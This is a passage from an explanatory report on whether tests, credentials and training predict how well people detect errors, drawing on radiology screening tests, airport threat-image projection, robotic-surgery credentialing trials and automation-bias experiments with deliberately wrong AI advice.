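In England, radiologists who read lung screening scans must take a similar annual test, PERFECTS. Its organisers monitor mild outliers in the next round and may require severe ones to retake the test and discuss their performance. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, June 2026) reported that lung screening still needed studies like those of PERFORMS to find out whether outliers miss more cancers.

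### Can a test predict who will improve?

An Australian study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a much higher correlation, but with a different outcome. The outcome was the change in readers' detection of cancer at work between the two years before the year of their first BREAST test and the two years after that year.

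Readers who caught more cancers in the test tended to improve more at work, with a correlation of 0.688. Readers who raised more false alarms in the test also tended to improve more. The correlation between improvement and specificity, the share of healthy cases a reader correctly clears, was −0.528. Together, the two scores accounted for 49% of the variation in improvement.

This pattern could arise because the readers who improved were more willing to recall women, rather than because they had better judgement. The 28 readers whose detection rose had median test scores of 92.5% for sensitivity and 66.5% for specificity. The other 13 had 85% and 83%. Under the signal detection model, these figures give a d′ of about 1.9 for those who improved and 2.0 for the rest, so the two groups were about equally good at telling cancers from healthy cases. AUC also barely correlated with improvement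 (0.071). The study measured improvement only by cancers found, which a reader can increase by recalling more women.

The readers who improved also marked the right spot more often (79% compared with 61%), which Qenam and colleagues argue shows that they had gained real skill. But someone who marks more places will hit more cancers, and the groups scored almost the same (0.755 and 0.750) on a combined measure that also penalises marks on healthy cases.

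The sample was also small and may not have been typical. Of 135 readers with records in New South Wales, 66 had taken a BREAST test by the end of 2018, and only 41 of those had records for all the years needed. With 41 readers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.688 is about 0.48 to 0.82. The researchers fitted their prediction to these readers and did not test it on new ones.

Much of the improvement may also have been chance. A reader with the group's median caseload would find about 44 cancers in two years. Even if their skill stayed the same, their rate would typically differ by about 12 cancers per 10,000 women between two such periods. The median rate rose by about 10 among those who improved and fell by 7 among the rest. Those who improved had started with lower rates than those who declined, as one would expect if some readers had been unlucky or lucky before the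 test. With so much chance in the outcome, a correlation of 0.69 is surprisingly high, and a larger study would probably find a weaker one.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Cancers are far more common in test sets than at work, and readers know that they are being tested and that their decisions can't harm a patient. Trieu and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may lead readers to recall more cases to catch more cancers.

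Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how much the setting matters. Over nine months, they added mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Each case had a fictitious name and went to one radiologist. They added cases so infrequently that cancers rose only from 0.3% to about 1% of the work, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test.

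Nine months after this ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers during normal work. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were not especially hard to see, since all six radiologists found them in the session. The false alarm rate was higher in the session (27%) than at work (20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

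The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. At work the radiologists had real patients, other duties and no reason to think anyone was testing them. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder when patients seem real. They could not completely isolate the effect of rarity, because radiologists would immediately become suspicious if half of a hospital's screening cases were cancers.

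Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of rarity by changing only how often targets appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this effect, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was not significantly smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than among novices.

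The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but it may be exaggerated. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some small studies with weaker results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people were told after every image whether they were right, which rarely happens at work. In most of the experiments, rare targets appeared in 2–5% of images, so the results provide less evidence about errors that occur once in 1,000 cases.

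A change in threshold alone can greatly change the detection rate. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 2. If they flag 20% of the healthy cases in a test, they will catch about 88% of the cancers. If they become more cautious at work and flag only 5% of healthy cases, they will catch about 64%, even though their judgement is just as good. An employer who relied on the test score would expect the reader to miss about 12 of every 100 cancers, but the reader would miss about 36.

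The test would still rank readers correctly if everyone's threshold shifted by the same amount, but not if some readers became much more reluctant than others to flag a case when cancers were rare. Even AUC cannot show which threshold a person will use at work.

A short test can't show whether someone will keep paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of supervisors, a short test with many errors to find may miss the weakness that matters most in a long, uneventful shift.

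### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports test screeners during their normal work. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

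Testing airport screeners with fictional threats during their normal work avoids some of the problems of a test session. Screeners face their usual queues and distractions and do not know which bag contains the next test, and the airport knows how many fictional threats there were. Employers could use the same approach to license supervisors of AI agents.

It is harder to tell whether the scores predict how well screeners detect real weapons. Real weapons are rare, and an airport may never learn about one that a screener missed, so its ordinary records are a poor check on the scores. A better check would be to send testers through with dummy weapons and see whether screeners with higher scores catch more of them. Without such a comparison, a high score shows only that a screener is good at spotting the inserted pictures.

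Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest two reasons for caution. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Ordinarily, 10% of displays contained a T. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 displays, each followed by feedback. For some students, the added displays were scattered through the task and all contained a T. For others, they came in a single block in the middle, and half contained a T. Both versions led the students to catch more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase in false alarms.

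Inserting targets can therefore improve the performance it is meant to measure. With the scattered displays, the insertions raised the share containing a T from a tenth to a quarter, and a later experiment suggested that the students did better because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback. This is good for safety while the insertions continue, but a screener's score may overstate how well they would do without inserted targets.

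In the second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the inserted displays. Detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often. Similarly, a screener who practises on pictures of guns may get better at finding guns but not at finding an unfamiliar explosive. The range of threats in the picture library may therefore matter as much as the number of tests.

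### How many errors does a test need?

Even a perfectly realistic test has to contain enough errors to measure a candidate's detection rate precisely. If a candidate catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 58% to 92%, so they could be mediocre or excellent.

No pass mark solves this problem. The table shows how often a good supervisor, who catches 80% of errors in the long run, and a mediocre one, who catches 60%, would pass a test with 20 errors:

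| Errors caught to pass | Good supervisor passes | Mediocre supervisor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 91% | 25% |
| 15 | 80% | 13% |
| 16 | 63% | 5% |

A pass mark of 14 lets through a quarter of mediocre candidates, and a pass mark of 16 fails more than a third of good ones.

The number of errors needed depends on the comparison. Suppose an examiner wants to show that a candidate is better than a fixed standard of 60%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of recognising a candidate whose true rate is 80%), the usual approximation is:

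n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 42

For 90% power, the test needs about 54 errors. Comparing two candidates takes more errors, because both scores are uncertain. To distinguish a candidate who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 60%, each needs to be tested on about 82 errors for 80% power, or 109 for 90%. If the second candidate catches 70%, each needs about 294 for 80% power.

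Reviews of real work have the same problem. If a radiologist refers too many people two quarters in a row, the company that reads most English lung screening scans reviews 25 of the radiologist's recent referrals. Babar and colleagues calculate that if the reviewer agrees with 80% of the referrals, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. They chose 25 partly to limit the work for reviewers.

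A test takes much longer if errors are realistically rare. A third of the cases in BREAST are cancers, so at its pace of 60 cases in two hours, a candidate could work through 82 cancers in about eight hours. If only 2% of cases contained errors, the candidate would need 4,100 cases and about 137 hours to see 82 errors.

Spreading seeded errors through normal work avoids a long examination but can take years. In the hospital experiment by Evans and colleagues, each radiologist received an average of fewer than four inserted cancers in nine months. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to give one radiologist 82. Inserting cancers more often would make them seem more common, which could make the radiologist more likely to find them.

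## Robotic surgery: what hospitals require and what training trials show

In robotic surgery, researchers have randomly assigned people to different courses and counted their errors afterwards. This is a fairer test of whether a course improves performance than most of the radiology studies, which compared people who had chosen their own training.

The robots now used in general surgery are remote-controlled tools, according to *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery* (Harris, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon sits at a console and controls robotic arms that move the instruments inside the patient. Because the surgeon is operating a tool rather than supervising an AI agent, the evidence applies to supervision only indirectly. The closest equivalent to a supervisor is the proctor, an experienced surgeon who watches a newcomer's first robotic operations and can take over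 if necessary.

### How surgeons get permission to use a robot

Hospitals credential surgeons by verifying their education and licence, then grant them privileges to perform particular procedures there. At an American College of Surgeons session in October 2025, the surgeon Alisa Coker compared credentialing to the key to a garage and privileging to the key to a particular car (Fox, 2025, *Special Session Focuses on Credentialing and Privileging in Robotic Surgery*). According to Harris and colleagues, no universally accepted standard exists for robotic general surgery.

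The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025) sets out the usual path. The surgeon first takes online courses, including one on the particular robot, which its manufacturer normally specifies. The surgeon then practises for at least 30 hours on a simulator or in a laboratory, scoring above 90% for dexterity and accuracy. After watching a proctor perform at least two operations, the surgeon operates with the proctor watching. New consultants do this ten times, and those who have completed a robotic fellowship five times. Finally, a hospital committee decides whether the surgeon may operate alone.

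A survey of policies from 42 US hospitals, published in 2021, found that most required a training course and a small number of proctored operations, averaging 3.2 (range 1 to 10). Thirty-four policies covered renewal. The average requirement for keeping privileges was about 7 robotic operations a year (range 1 to 15), and only 11 policies limited how long a surgeon could go between operations. Few policies described objective assessment of the surgeon's performance or monitoring of patients' outcomes.

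A serious weakness can easily go unnoticed in a few proctored operations. A surgeon who makes a dangerous mistake in one operation out of ten has a 73% chance of getting through three operations without making one, and a 35% chance of getting through ten.

Seven operations a year also gives a surgeon little practice, whereas American radiologists must read 960 mammograms every two years. The Royal College suggests that the early learning curve lasts at least 20 operations, which would take nearly three years at that pace. A hospital could not learn much from the surgeon's results either. A surgeon with a serious complication rate of 10%, twice a colleague's 5%, would still have a 23% chance of having no serious complications in two years, or 14 operations.

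The Royal College published an earlier version of its requirements in 2023. Burke, Devine and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic surgery governance structures*, summarise that version, which was less strict:

| Requirement | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or laboratory practice | 9 hours | 30 hours |
| Proctored operations (after a robotic fellowship) | 10 (5) | 10 (5) |
| Simulator exercises to pass every two years | 5 | 10 |
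| Operations per year | 20 | 20 complex ones, plus simpler ones |
| Break after which surgeons need a fresh check | 90 days | 60 days |
| Caseload that exempts surgeons from these renewal checks | More than 50 in two years | More than 50 a year |

The Royal College of Surgeons of England chose the 2025 numbers after consulting surgeons, other experts and industry. It calls them indicative because clear long-term evidence is sparse. A hospital would therefore struggle to show that 30 hours of practice makes surgeons safer than 9. The exemption for busy surgeons is also hard to reconcile with the college's statement that caseload alone cannot determine competence. A surgeon who does 60 operations a year with the same bad habit would not have to take the simulator exercises that might reveal it.

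Manufacturers have a strong influence on these credentials. Burke and colleagues searched for guidance on governing robotic surgery that did not come from industry and found only three documents, all from surgical bodies in Britain and Ireland. They note that manufacturers currently recommend the proctors, who may therefore have a conflict of interest when judging whether a surgeon is ready to use the company's machine.

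Insurers can also influence what hospitals require. Coker told the American College of Surgeons session that leaders at Johns Hopkins, her former hospital, rejected her first proposal for a credentialing policy because they did not want more bureaucracy. A few years later, the hospital's malpractice insurer refused to cover robotic operations without a credentialing policy, and the hospital adopted one.

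Another speaker, Thomas Varghese, said that surgeons were much more likely to have lasting success with the robot if they did more than three proctored operations, and more than 20 operations in the first 90 days. In Fox's report, these figures are about whether surgeons keep using the robot, not whether their patients do well. Surgeons who struggle early may do fewer operations, so a high early caseload may not cause later success.

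The Institute for Surgical Excellence (ISE), an American charity, has proposed stronger requirements. ISE's *Robotic Surgery Credentialing Initiative* calls for prior training, quantitative assessment of surgical performance and continued monitoring. Quantitative assessment and continued monitoring were rare among the 42 hospitals surveyed.

Proctors qualify largely through experience. If a hospital has to bring in an outside proctor, the Royal College expects that person to have done more than 100 operations on the same type of robot and to have been a consultant for at least five years. The proctor must also have videos of their own operations and be on the manufacturer's approved list. Someone who meets these requirements probably operates well, but the requirements do not show how reliably they notice another surgeon's mistakes. Hospitals could test this by asking proctors to find errors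 planted in recorded operations.

Under current British arrangements, a visiting proctor from Europe or the United States may give advice but cannot legally take over part of the operation. If the proctor notices a mistake, they may have to rely on the surgeon who made it to correct it.

### Does training reduce errors?

Sixty-six experts from surgical societies developed the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS), a basic skills course. Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial at 12 teaching centres (*Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum*). They enrolled 123 surgeons and trainees with little robotic experience, and 99 completed the trial.

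Three groups took the FRS course. They had to pass a knowledge test, then practise seven tasks until they matched a standard based on experts' average performance. One group practised on a physical model called the Dome, and the other two each used a different virtual reality simulator. The control group took whatever robotic course their hospital offered, which usually included some or all of the manufacturer's curriculum.

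Before and after training, everyone performed five tasks on bird tissue, such as tying knots and cutting. Raters counted errors in videos of the tasks with a 32-item checklist, without knowing which group a person was in or whether a video came from before or after training. Errors fell by 47% to 55% in every group, including the control group. After training, the groups did not differ significantly in errors (p = 0.59) or speed (p = 0.55).

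The trial therefore suggests that robotic training works, but not that FRS works better than existing courses. Practice may explain some of the general improvement, because participants took the same test twice.

The claim in the title rests on a further analysis, in which Satava and colleagues adjusted for differences in background. By the end of the trial, the control group included ten attendings (fully qualified surgeons), compared with three or four in each of the other groups, and attendings had done better than residents on the first test. After the adjustment, residents and fellows who had trained on the Dome made fewer errors than those in the control group, but the Dome group had only four fellows and the control group had two. Neither of the virtual reality groups made significantly fewer errors than the controls.

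People assigned to FRS also dropped out more often than the controls (about 23% compared with 9%). If those who struggled to reach the experts' standard were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how much the course improved people's skills.

The trial cannot show that the courses are equally good either. Satava and colleagues planned it with only 50% power, so it had an even chance of missing a difference of the size they expected. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci robot, funded the trial but did not help design it.

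Other trials have tested the method behind FRS, called *proficiency-based progression*. Researchers divide a task into steps and list specific errors that a rater can mark as having happened or not. Experienced surgeons do the task, and their average score becomes the benchmark. Trainees then practise with feedback until they reach that benchmark, instead of stopping after a fixed number of hours.

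*Proficiency-based progression training for robotic surgery skills training* (2022) reports a randomised trial with 36 junior residents who had never used a surgical robot. Half trained with this method and half received standard training in stitching and tying knots:

| | Proficiency-based training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the benchmark | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Average errors before training | 18.3 | 15.9 |
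| Average errors after training | 8.9 | 15.4 |

The share of residents who reached the benchmark was four times as high in the first group as in the other. The trial's summary describes the first group as about ten times as likely to demonstrate proficiency, but ten is the ratio of the odds. Even with the better training method, a third of the residents fell short in the final assessment, so an employer would need to test people at the end of such a course rather than accept attendance as proof of skill.

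A Belgian trial helps show which part of the method matters. In *Randomised trial on the economic impact of proficiency‐based progression* (Puliatti, Rodriguez Peñaranda and colleagues, 2026), 47 medical students learned to join a bladder and urethra on a chicken model. Three groups received feedback on the listed steps and errors. Experienced robotic surgeons taught the fourth group without measuring those steps and errors.

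| Preparation before practice | Feedback on listed errors | Reached the benchmark | Average practice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online course with a required pass mark | Yes | 12 of 12 | 3.0 hours |
| Same course, no pass mark | Yes | 12 of 12 | 3.4 hours |
| Lectures | Yes | 11 of 11 | 6.0 hours |
| Reading papers alone | No | 7 of 12 | 7.75 hours |

Requiring a pass mark in the online course, the part most like a written credential, reduced practice time by only about 25 minutes. Everyone who received detailed feedback on their errors reached the benchmark, even without the required pass mark. The fourth group also had different preparation and teachers, so the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

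Both trials assessed all trainees with the kind of measurements that only some had used in training. Those trainees knew exactly which errors would count against them, while the others might have improved in ways the measurements did not cover. In the Belgian trial, the researchers had also developed the measurements and the training method. Ideally, someone else should test the method's graduates on a different task.

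Developing the measurements for the Belgian course cost €132,377, which made the full method expensive for small groups. It cost €14,139 per trainee with 12 trainees, compared with €7,067 for the apprenticeship approach, but only €3,373 per trainee with 500. Puliatti and colleagues say that the two approaches cost the same at about 25 trainees, but their costs per trainee imply about 33.

Proficiency-based training has also reduced errors in other areas of medicine. Mazzone, Puliatti and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis on the Impact of Proficiency-based Progression*, found 12 randomised trials with 239 participants, none of them about robotic surgery. They could combine error counts from eight of the trials, with 151 participants. In those eight, the training reduced errors by about 60% (95% confidence interval 46% to 70%). The 12 trials covered tasks as varied as keyhole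 gallbladder removal, anaesthesia and communication between staff, which makes it more plausible that the method would also help in other jobs.

The scoring method can greatly affect who earns a credential. In the FRS trial, agreement between raters averaged between 0.82 and 0.97 on the checklist of errors, but only 0.40 to 0.67 on GEARS, a scale that asks for general judgements of qualities such as dexterity and efficiency. Harris and colleagues call GEARS the most widely validated tool for assessing robotic skill. If two examiners often disagree about the same video, a borderline candidate's result will depend partly on who watches it.

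Surgeons can also get good general ratings despite making errors. *Pan-European Training Program for Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy (LEARNBOT)* describes surgeons practising two of the joins needed in a complex pancreatic operation. In their last attempt at joining the pancreas to the bowel, they had a median general skill score of 3.7 out of 5, which the researchers called above average, but made a median of six errors.

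### Do surgeons notice errors?

Very few studies measure how well surgeons notice errors. After training, a surgeon could make fewer errors but be no better at noticing their remaining errors or a colleague's.

One study suggests that people who perform surgical tasks well are also better at spotting surgical errors. Participants inspected 22 synthetic models of common surgical procedures, some containing deliberate mistakes, and were filmed performing two surgical tasks on a bench. Their scores for finding errors correlated with their skill at removing a cyst (0.69) and at closing a cut in the bowel (0.54).

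These correlations are much higher than the correlation of 0.19 between British radiologists' test scores and the cancers they found at work. However, all the surgical scores came from exercises, and the mistakes were simple ones in finished models. A proctor has to notice a mistake during an operation, early enough to prevent harm.

Training can also improve people's ability to spot someone else's errors. In the randomised study *Can residents detect errors in technique while observing central line insertions?*, surgical residents who watched an instructional video on how to insert a central line (a tube that goes into a large vein) were better at identifying errors in technique than residents who had not seen it. Of these studies, this is the closest to a test of supervisor training, though it tested only a video. People who expect to be asked about errors also probably watch more carefully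 than a proctor does late in a routine operation.

Hospitals could use recordings to estimate how often surgeons notice their own errors. Pugh, Law and Cohen (2020), in *Use of error management theory to quantify and characterize residents' error recovery strategies*, reviewed videos of 20 residents repairing a hernia on a simulator. The residents made 314 errors, about 16 each, and the researchers recorded when the residents detected an error and how they recovered. A hospital using this method would need reviewers to judge from the surgeon's behaviour whether an uncorrected error went unnoticed or seemed too minor to fix.

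Asking surgeons how well they notice errors would be much easier, but their answers may be unreliable. Walshaw, Fadel and colleagues point out in *Essential components and validation of multi-specialty robotic surgical training curricula* that self-assessments often correlate poorly with independent ones. Trainees' assessments of each other may be more useful. In *Video-based learning of coping strategies for common errors improves laparoscopy training*, a randomised study of stitching and knot tying in keyhole surgery, participants practised in pairs and scored each other with checklists. Comparing such scores with an expert's would give some idea of how well trainees notice a partner's errors.

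Surgical teams also practise taking over when a robotic operation goes wrong. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulations in which a team had to switch from robotic to open prostate surgery. The time this took fell by 55%, and slower switches tended to involve more errors. Supervisors of other machines may need similar practice, because after noticing a problem they must also take over competently. The simulations measured how quickly the team responded once it had to switch, not whether anyone noticed that a switch was needed.

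### Do credentials reduce harm to patients?

Training has a much clearer effect on test performance than on patients. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) combined studies from many areas of healthcare to compare simulation courses that require people to reach a standard with those that do not. Requiring the standard had a large effect on skill, but only small favourable effects on behaviour in practice and on patients.

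Gains on a simulator are likely to shrink in the hospital. A neater knot may make no difference to most patients, and their recovery also depends on their health, the rest of the team and later care. Few trials have measured the effects of training on patients. Of the 12 trials that Mazzone and colleagues reviewed, only one measured outcomes for patients or the health system, and it had 12 participants.

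The evidence on complete robotic courses is weaker still. Walshaw and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of robotic training for evidence on what trainees thought of the course, what they learned, whether they used it at work and whether the training had lasting results. No study covered all four, and only five were randomised. *A systematic review of comprehensive Robotic-assisted surgical (RAS) curricula* found 29 courses but no randomised evaluations.

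The evidence for simulator scores is similarly limited. *Current standards for training in robot assisted surgery and endourology* covers 75 studies of training for robotic surgery and for operations on the urinary tract through a scope. Of the many simulators available, only four had shown predictive validity, meaning that scores on them predicted how well people later operated. A pass mark of 90% means little for patients unless people who reach it go on to operate better than people who don't.

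Data from real operations may be a better basis for a credential. Surgical robots can automatically record how the surgeon moves the controls and instruments. *Association between objective performance indicators and patient outcomes in robotic surgery* (2025) reviews nine studies that linked such recordings to outcomes including blood loss, recovery of bladder control and whether cancer remained at the edge of the removed tissue. These links do not prove that better movements caused better outcomes, because scarred or bleeding tissue may make the surgeon's movements less smooth and also make complications more likely.

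No published study appears to have tested whether hospitals with stricter rules for robotic privileges have fewer complications. Comparing a hospital's complication rates before and after it introduces such rules would be misleading, because its surgeons would also be gaining experience. Suppose ten surgeons start using a robot and each does 20 operations a year. If complications occur in 10% of a surgeon's first 20 operations and 5% of later ones, the hospital will have 20 complications in the first year and 10 in the second. A credentialing policy introduced between the two years would seem to have halved complications even if it had no effect.

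*Evaluation of an Error-Reduction Training Program for Surgical Residents* compared records from 12 months before the training with those from six months after it. The 32 residents analysed had fewer complications and errors after the training, but residents normally improve over such a period, so the training may explain only part of the improvement.

The choice of patients can also distort comparisons. In *The influence of proficiency-based progression training on peri-operative and survival outcomes*, a study of robotic surgery for womb cancer, consultants picked training cases to suit the trainee's experience, considering the patient's weight, other illnesses and the complexity of the operation. This is good care, but trainees may then have results as good as their teachers' because they operate on easier patients. Similarly, if a hospital gives its hardest cases to its most qualified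 surgeons, their complication rates may make their credentials look useless.

A fairer study could use rule changes that surgeons did not choose. If an insurer required all its hospitals to adopt stricter rules and set the dates at random, researchers could compare hospitals that had already changed with those still waiting. They would need to adjust for how ill the patients were and how many robotic operations each surgeon had done. They would also need to count the patients of surgeons who lost their privileges, since a hospital could lower its robotic complication rate just by moving risky patients to open surgery.

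## Experiments with wrong AI advice: does expertise or training protect?

Researchers have shown doctors, nurses and students advice from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong, and counted how often participants followed the wrong advice. This tests checking more directly than studies of surgical robots, which give the surgeon no opinion to check. Someone who follows wrong advice has failed to catch an error, so these experiments come close to measuring a supervisor's detection rate. The task is still easier than supervising an AI agent, because participants usually judge one case at a time and have the evidence in front of them.

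### Earlier studies of radiologists

Sánchez's 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, takes the clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard score that runs from normal or harmless to highly suspicious. The radiologists also saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had supplied. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

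| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers chose a wrong category more often than the right one. In a press release quoted by TechTarget, Dratsch said it was surprising that they were affected at all. The table does not compare wrong advice with unaided reading, so part of the drop may come from losing the help of a right suggestion rather than from being misled.

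All three groups scored almost the same when the AI's suggestions were right. An employer who tested readers alongside an AI system that was nearly always right would therefore see little difference between a novice and a veteran. The difference appears only when the advice is wrong, so a test for supervisors has to include wrong advice.

A 2024 analysis covered 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 patients, some with predictions from a real AI system and some without. For each X-ray, they gave the probability that each of 15 findings was present. The researchers measured error as the distance between this probability and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain from AI was the error without it minus the error with it.

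Gains ranged from about −1.3 to 1.4 points, so AI made some radiologists worse. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain. When the researchers used all three together to predict gains, the radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09. Measured skill did not predict the gain either, although radiologists who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it.

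These last two results are consistent. If the amount by which AI reduces a radiologist's error does not depend on their unaided error, then their error with AI rises point for point with their unaided error. Suppose two radiologists have unaided errors of 8 and 12, and AI reduces each by 0.1. Their errors with AI are 7.9 and 11.9, so the better radiologist is still much better even though AI helped both equally.

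When the researchers measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another, they found no link between the two. Measuring both on the same cases made weaker radiologists seem to gain more, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a few unaided cases will usually do better on them the next time, with or without AI.

For credentials, a person's accuracy with AI matters more than how much the AI improves it, because a hospital needs to know whose decisions will be right once the AI is in use. A test of unaided reading helps to predict this, and the hospital does not have to look for a special talent for working with machines. Years of experience might also predict accuracy with AI, even though they do not predict the improvement, but a test measures skill more directly.

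This finding covers accuracy on all cases, including those where the AI was right, so it does not show who would catch the AI's errors. It also does not contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because experienced radiologists might resist both bad and good advice more than others do, and their average gain in accuracy would then be no larger.

### Specialists and false AI findings

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists with three levels of credentials. Each looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

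The researchers looked at how readers rated these false findings, and whether they noticed the real aneurysms:

| Readers (three in each group) | False findings rated certainly harmless, without AI | With AI | Aneurysms found, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

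The software's false findings swayed the residents most and did not change the neuroradiologists' ratings overall. The residents recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false findings with AI, compared with 9 without it. But the software also helped the residents most. They missed almost a third of the aneurysms without it and none with it. An employer might pick residents to work with the AI's help but would want neuroradiologists to check its findings.

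With three people in each group, one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could change the result. The neuroradiologists differed from the others in experience as well as certification, so experience rather than the certificate may have protected them.

People sometimes followed false advice even though they had noticed it was false. Two radiologists told the researchers that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI even if they doubted it. Better training would not solve this problem if overruling the AI still carried a legal risk.

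Kim and colleagues tested false alarms, but a supervisor also has to notice what the AI leaves out. Many of their readers trusted the software not to miss much. A 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues suggests this trust can be dangerous. Ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the AI missed cancers in 14 cases and raised false alarms in another 14. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

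That is a fall from about ten cancers in 14 to between five and six, among people who already did this work for a living. Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms more easily than they make up for missing prompts, and advise vendors to concentrate on reducing misses (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). A false alarm gives the reader something to inspect, but to catch a cancer the AI missed, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as if the AI were not there.

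### A certificate in wound care

Few experiments have compared people with and without a particular certificate. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues did so in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, with 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany. The participants judged from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin around the edge of chronic wounds. They assessed six photographs alone and then six with recommendations from an AI system. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants that this was possible.

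Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the difference is about half a recommendation per person. Adjusting for measured skill, profession, age, gender and opinion of the system reduced the gap to 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 19.6).

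Participants who judged more of the six unaided photographs correctly also agreed less often with wrong advice. Each additional correct photograph was associated with about four percentage points less agreement, so the difference associated with the certificate was about as large as that for three more correct photographs. But six photographs are a very short test, so some of the certificate's apparent benefit may be skill that the test missed.

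Physicians were also less likely than nurses to agree with wrong advice, by 9.1 points after adjustment. Without adjustment, the rates were almost the same, at 37.5% for physicians and 39.4% for nurses. As with radiographers who read mammograms, training in the specific task seems to matter at least as much as a medical degree.

Kücking and colleagues did not assign the training at random. People who seek a wound care certificate probably care more about wounds and see more of them, so we cannot tell from the gap how much a compulsory course would help. The same problem arises with the voluntary certification of doctors.

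### Better judgement or just more doubt?

Kücking and colleagues reported how often people agreed with wrong advice but not how often they rejected correct advice, so their certified participants may have been better at judging the advice or just more sceptical of all of it. The difference matters a lot to a hospital whose AI is usually right, because more sceptical staff could also reject more correct advice.

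In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of displaying AI advice, the advice was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases, but about two thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. They caught about 39% of the errors and rejected about 28% of the correct advice.

With one display, participants overrode 43.8% of wrong advice and 32.2% of right advice. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. The signal detection measure d′, which reflects how well people tell right advice from wrong, is about 0.3 for the first display and 0.4 for the second, so participants could barely tell the difference with either. The displays mainly changed how often they followed the AI. When supervisors are this poor at spotting wrong advice, some cases are probably better left to the AI alone.

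Two other studies suggest that expertise can improve judgement as well as increase doubt. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Correct feedback raised accuracy by similar amounts among all participants (13.4 percentage points) and among students (13.0). Wrong feedback lowered it twice as much among students (9.6 points) as among all participants (4.8).

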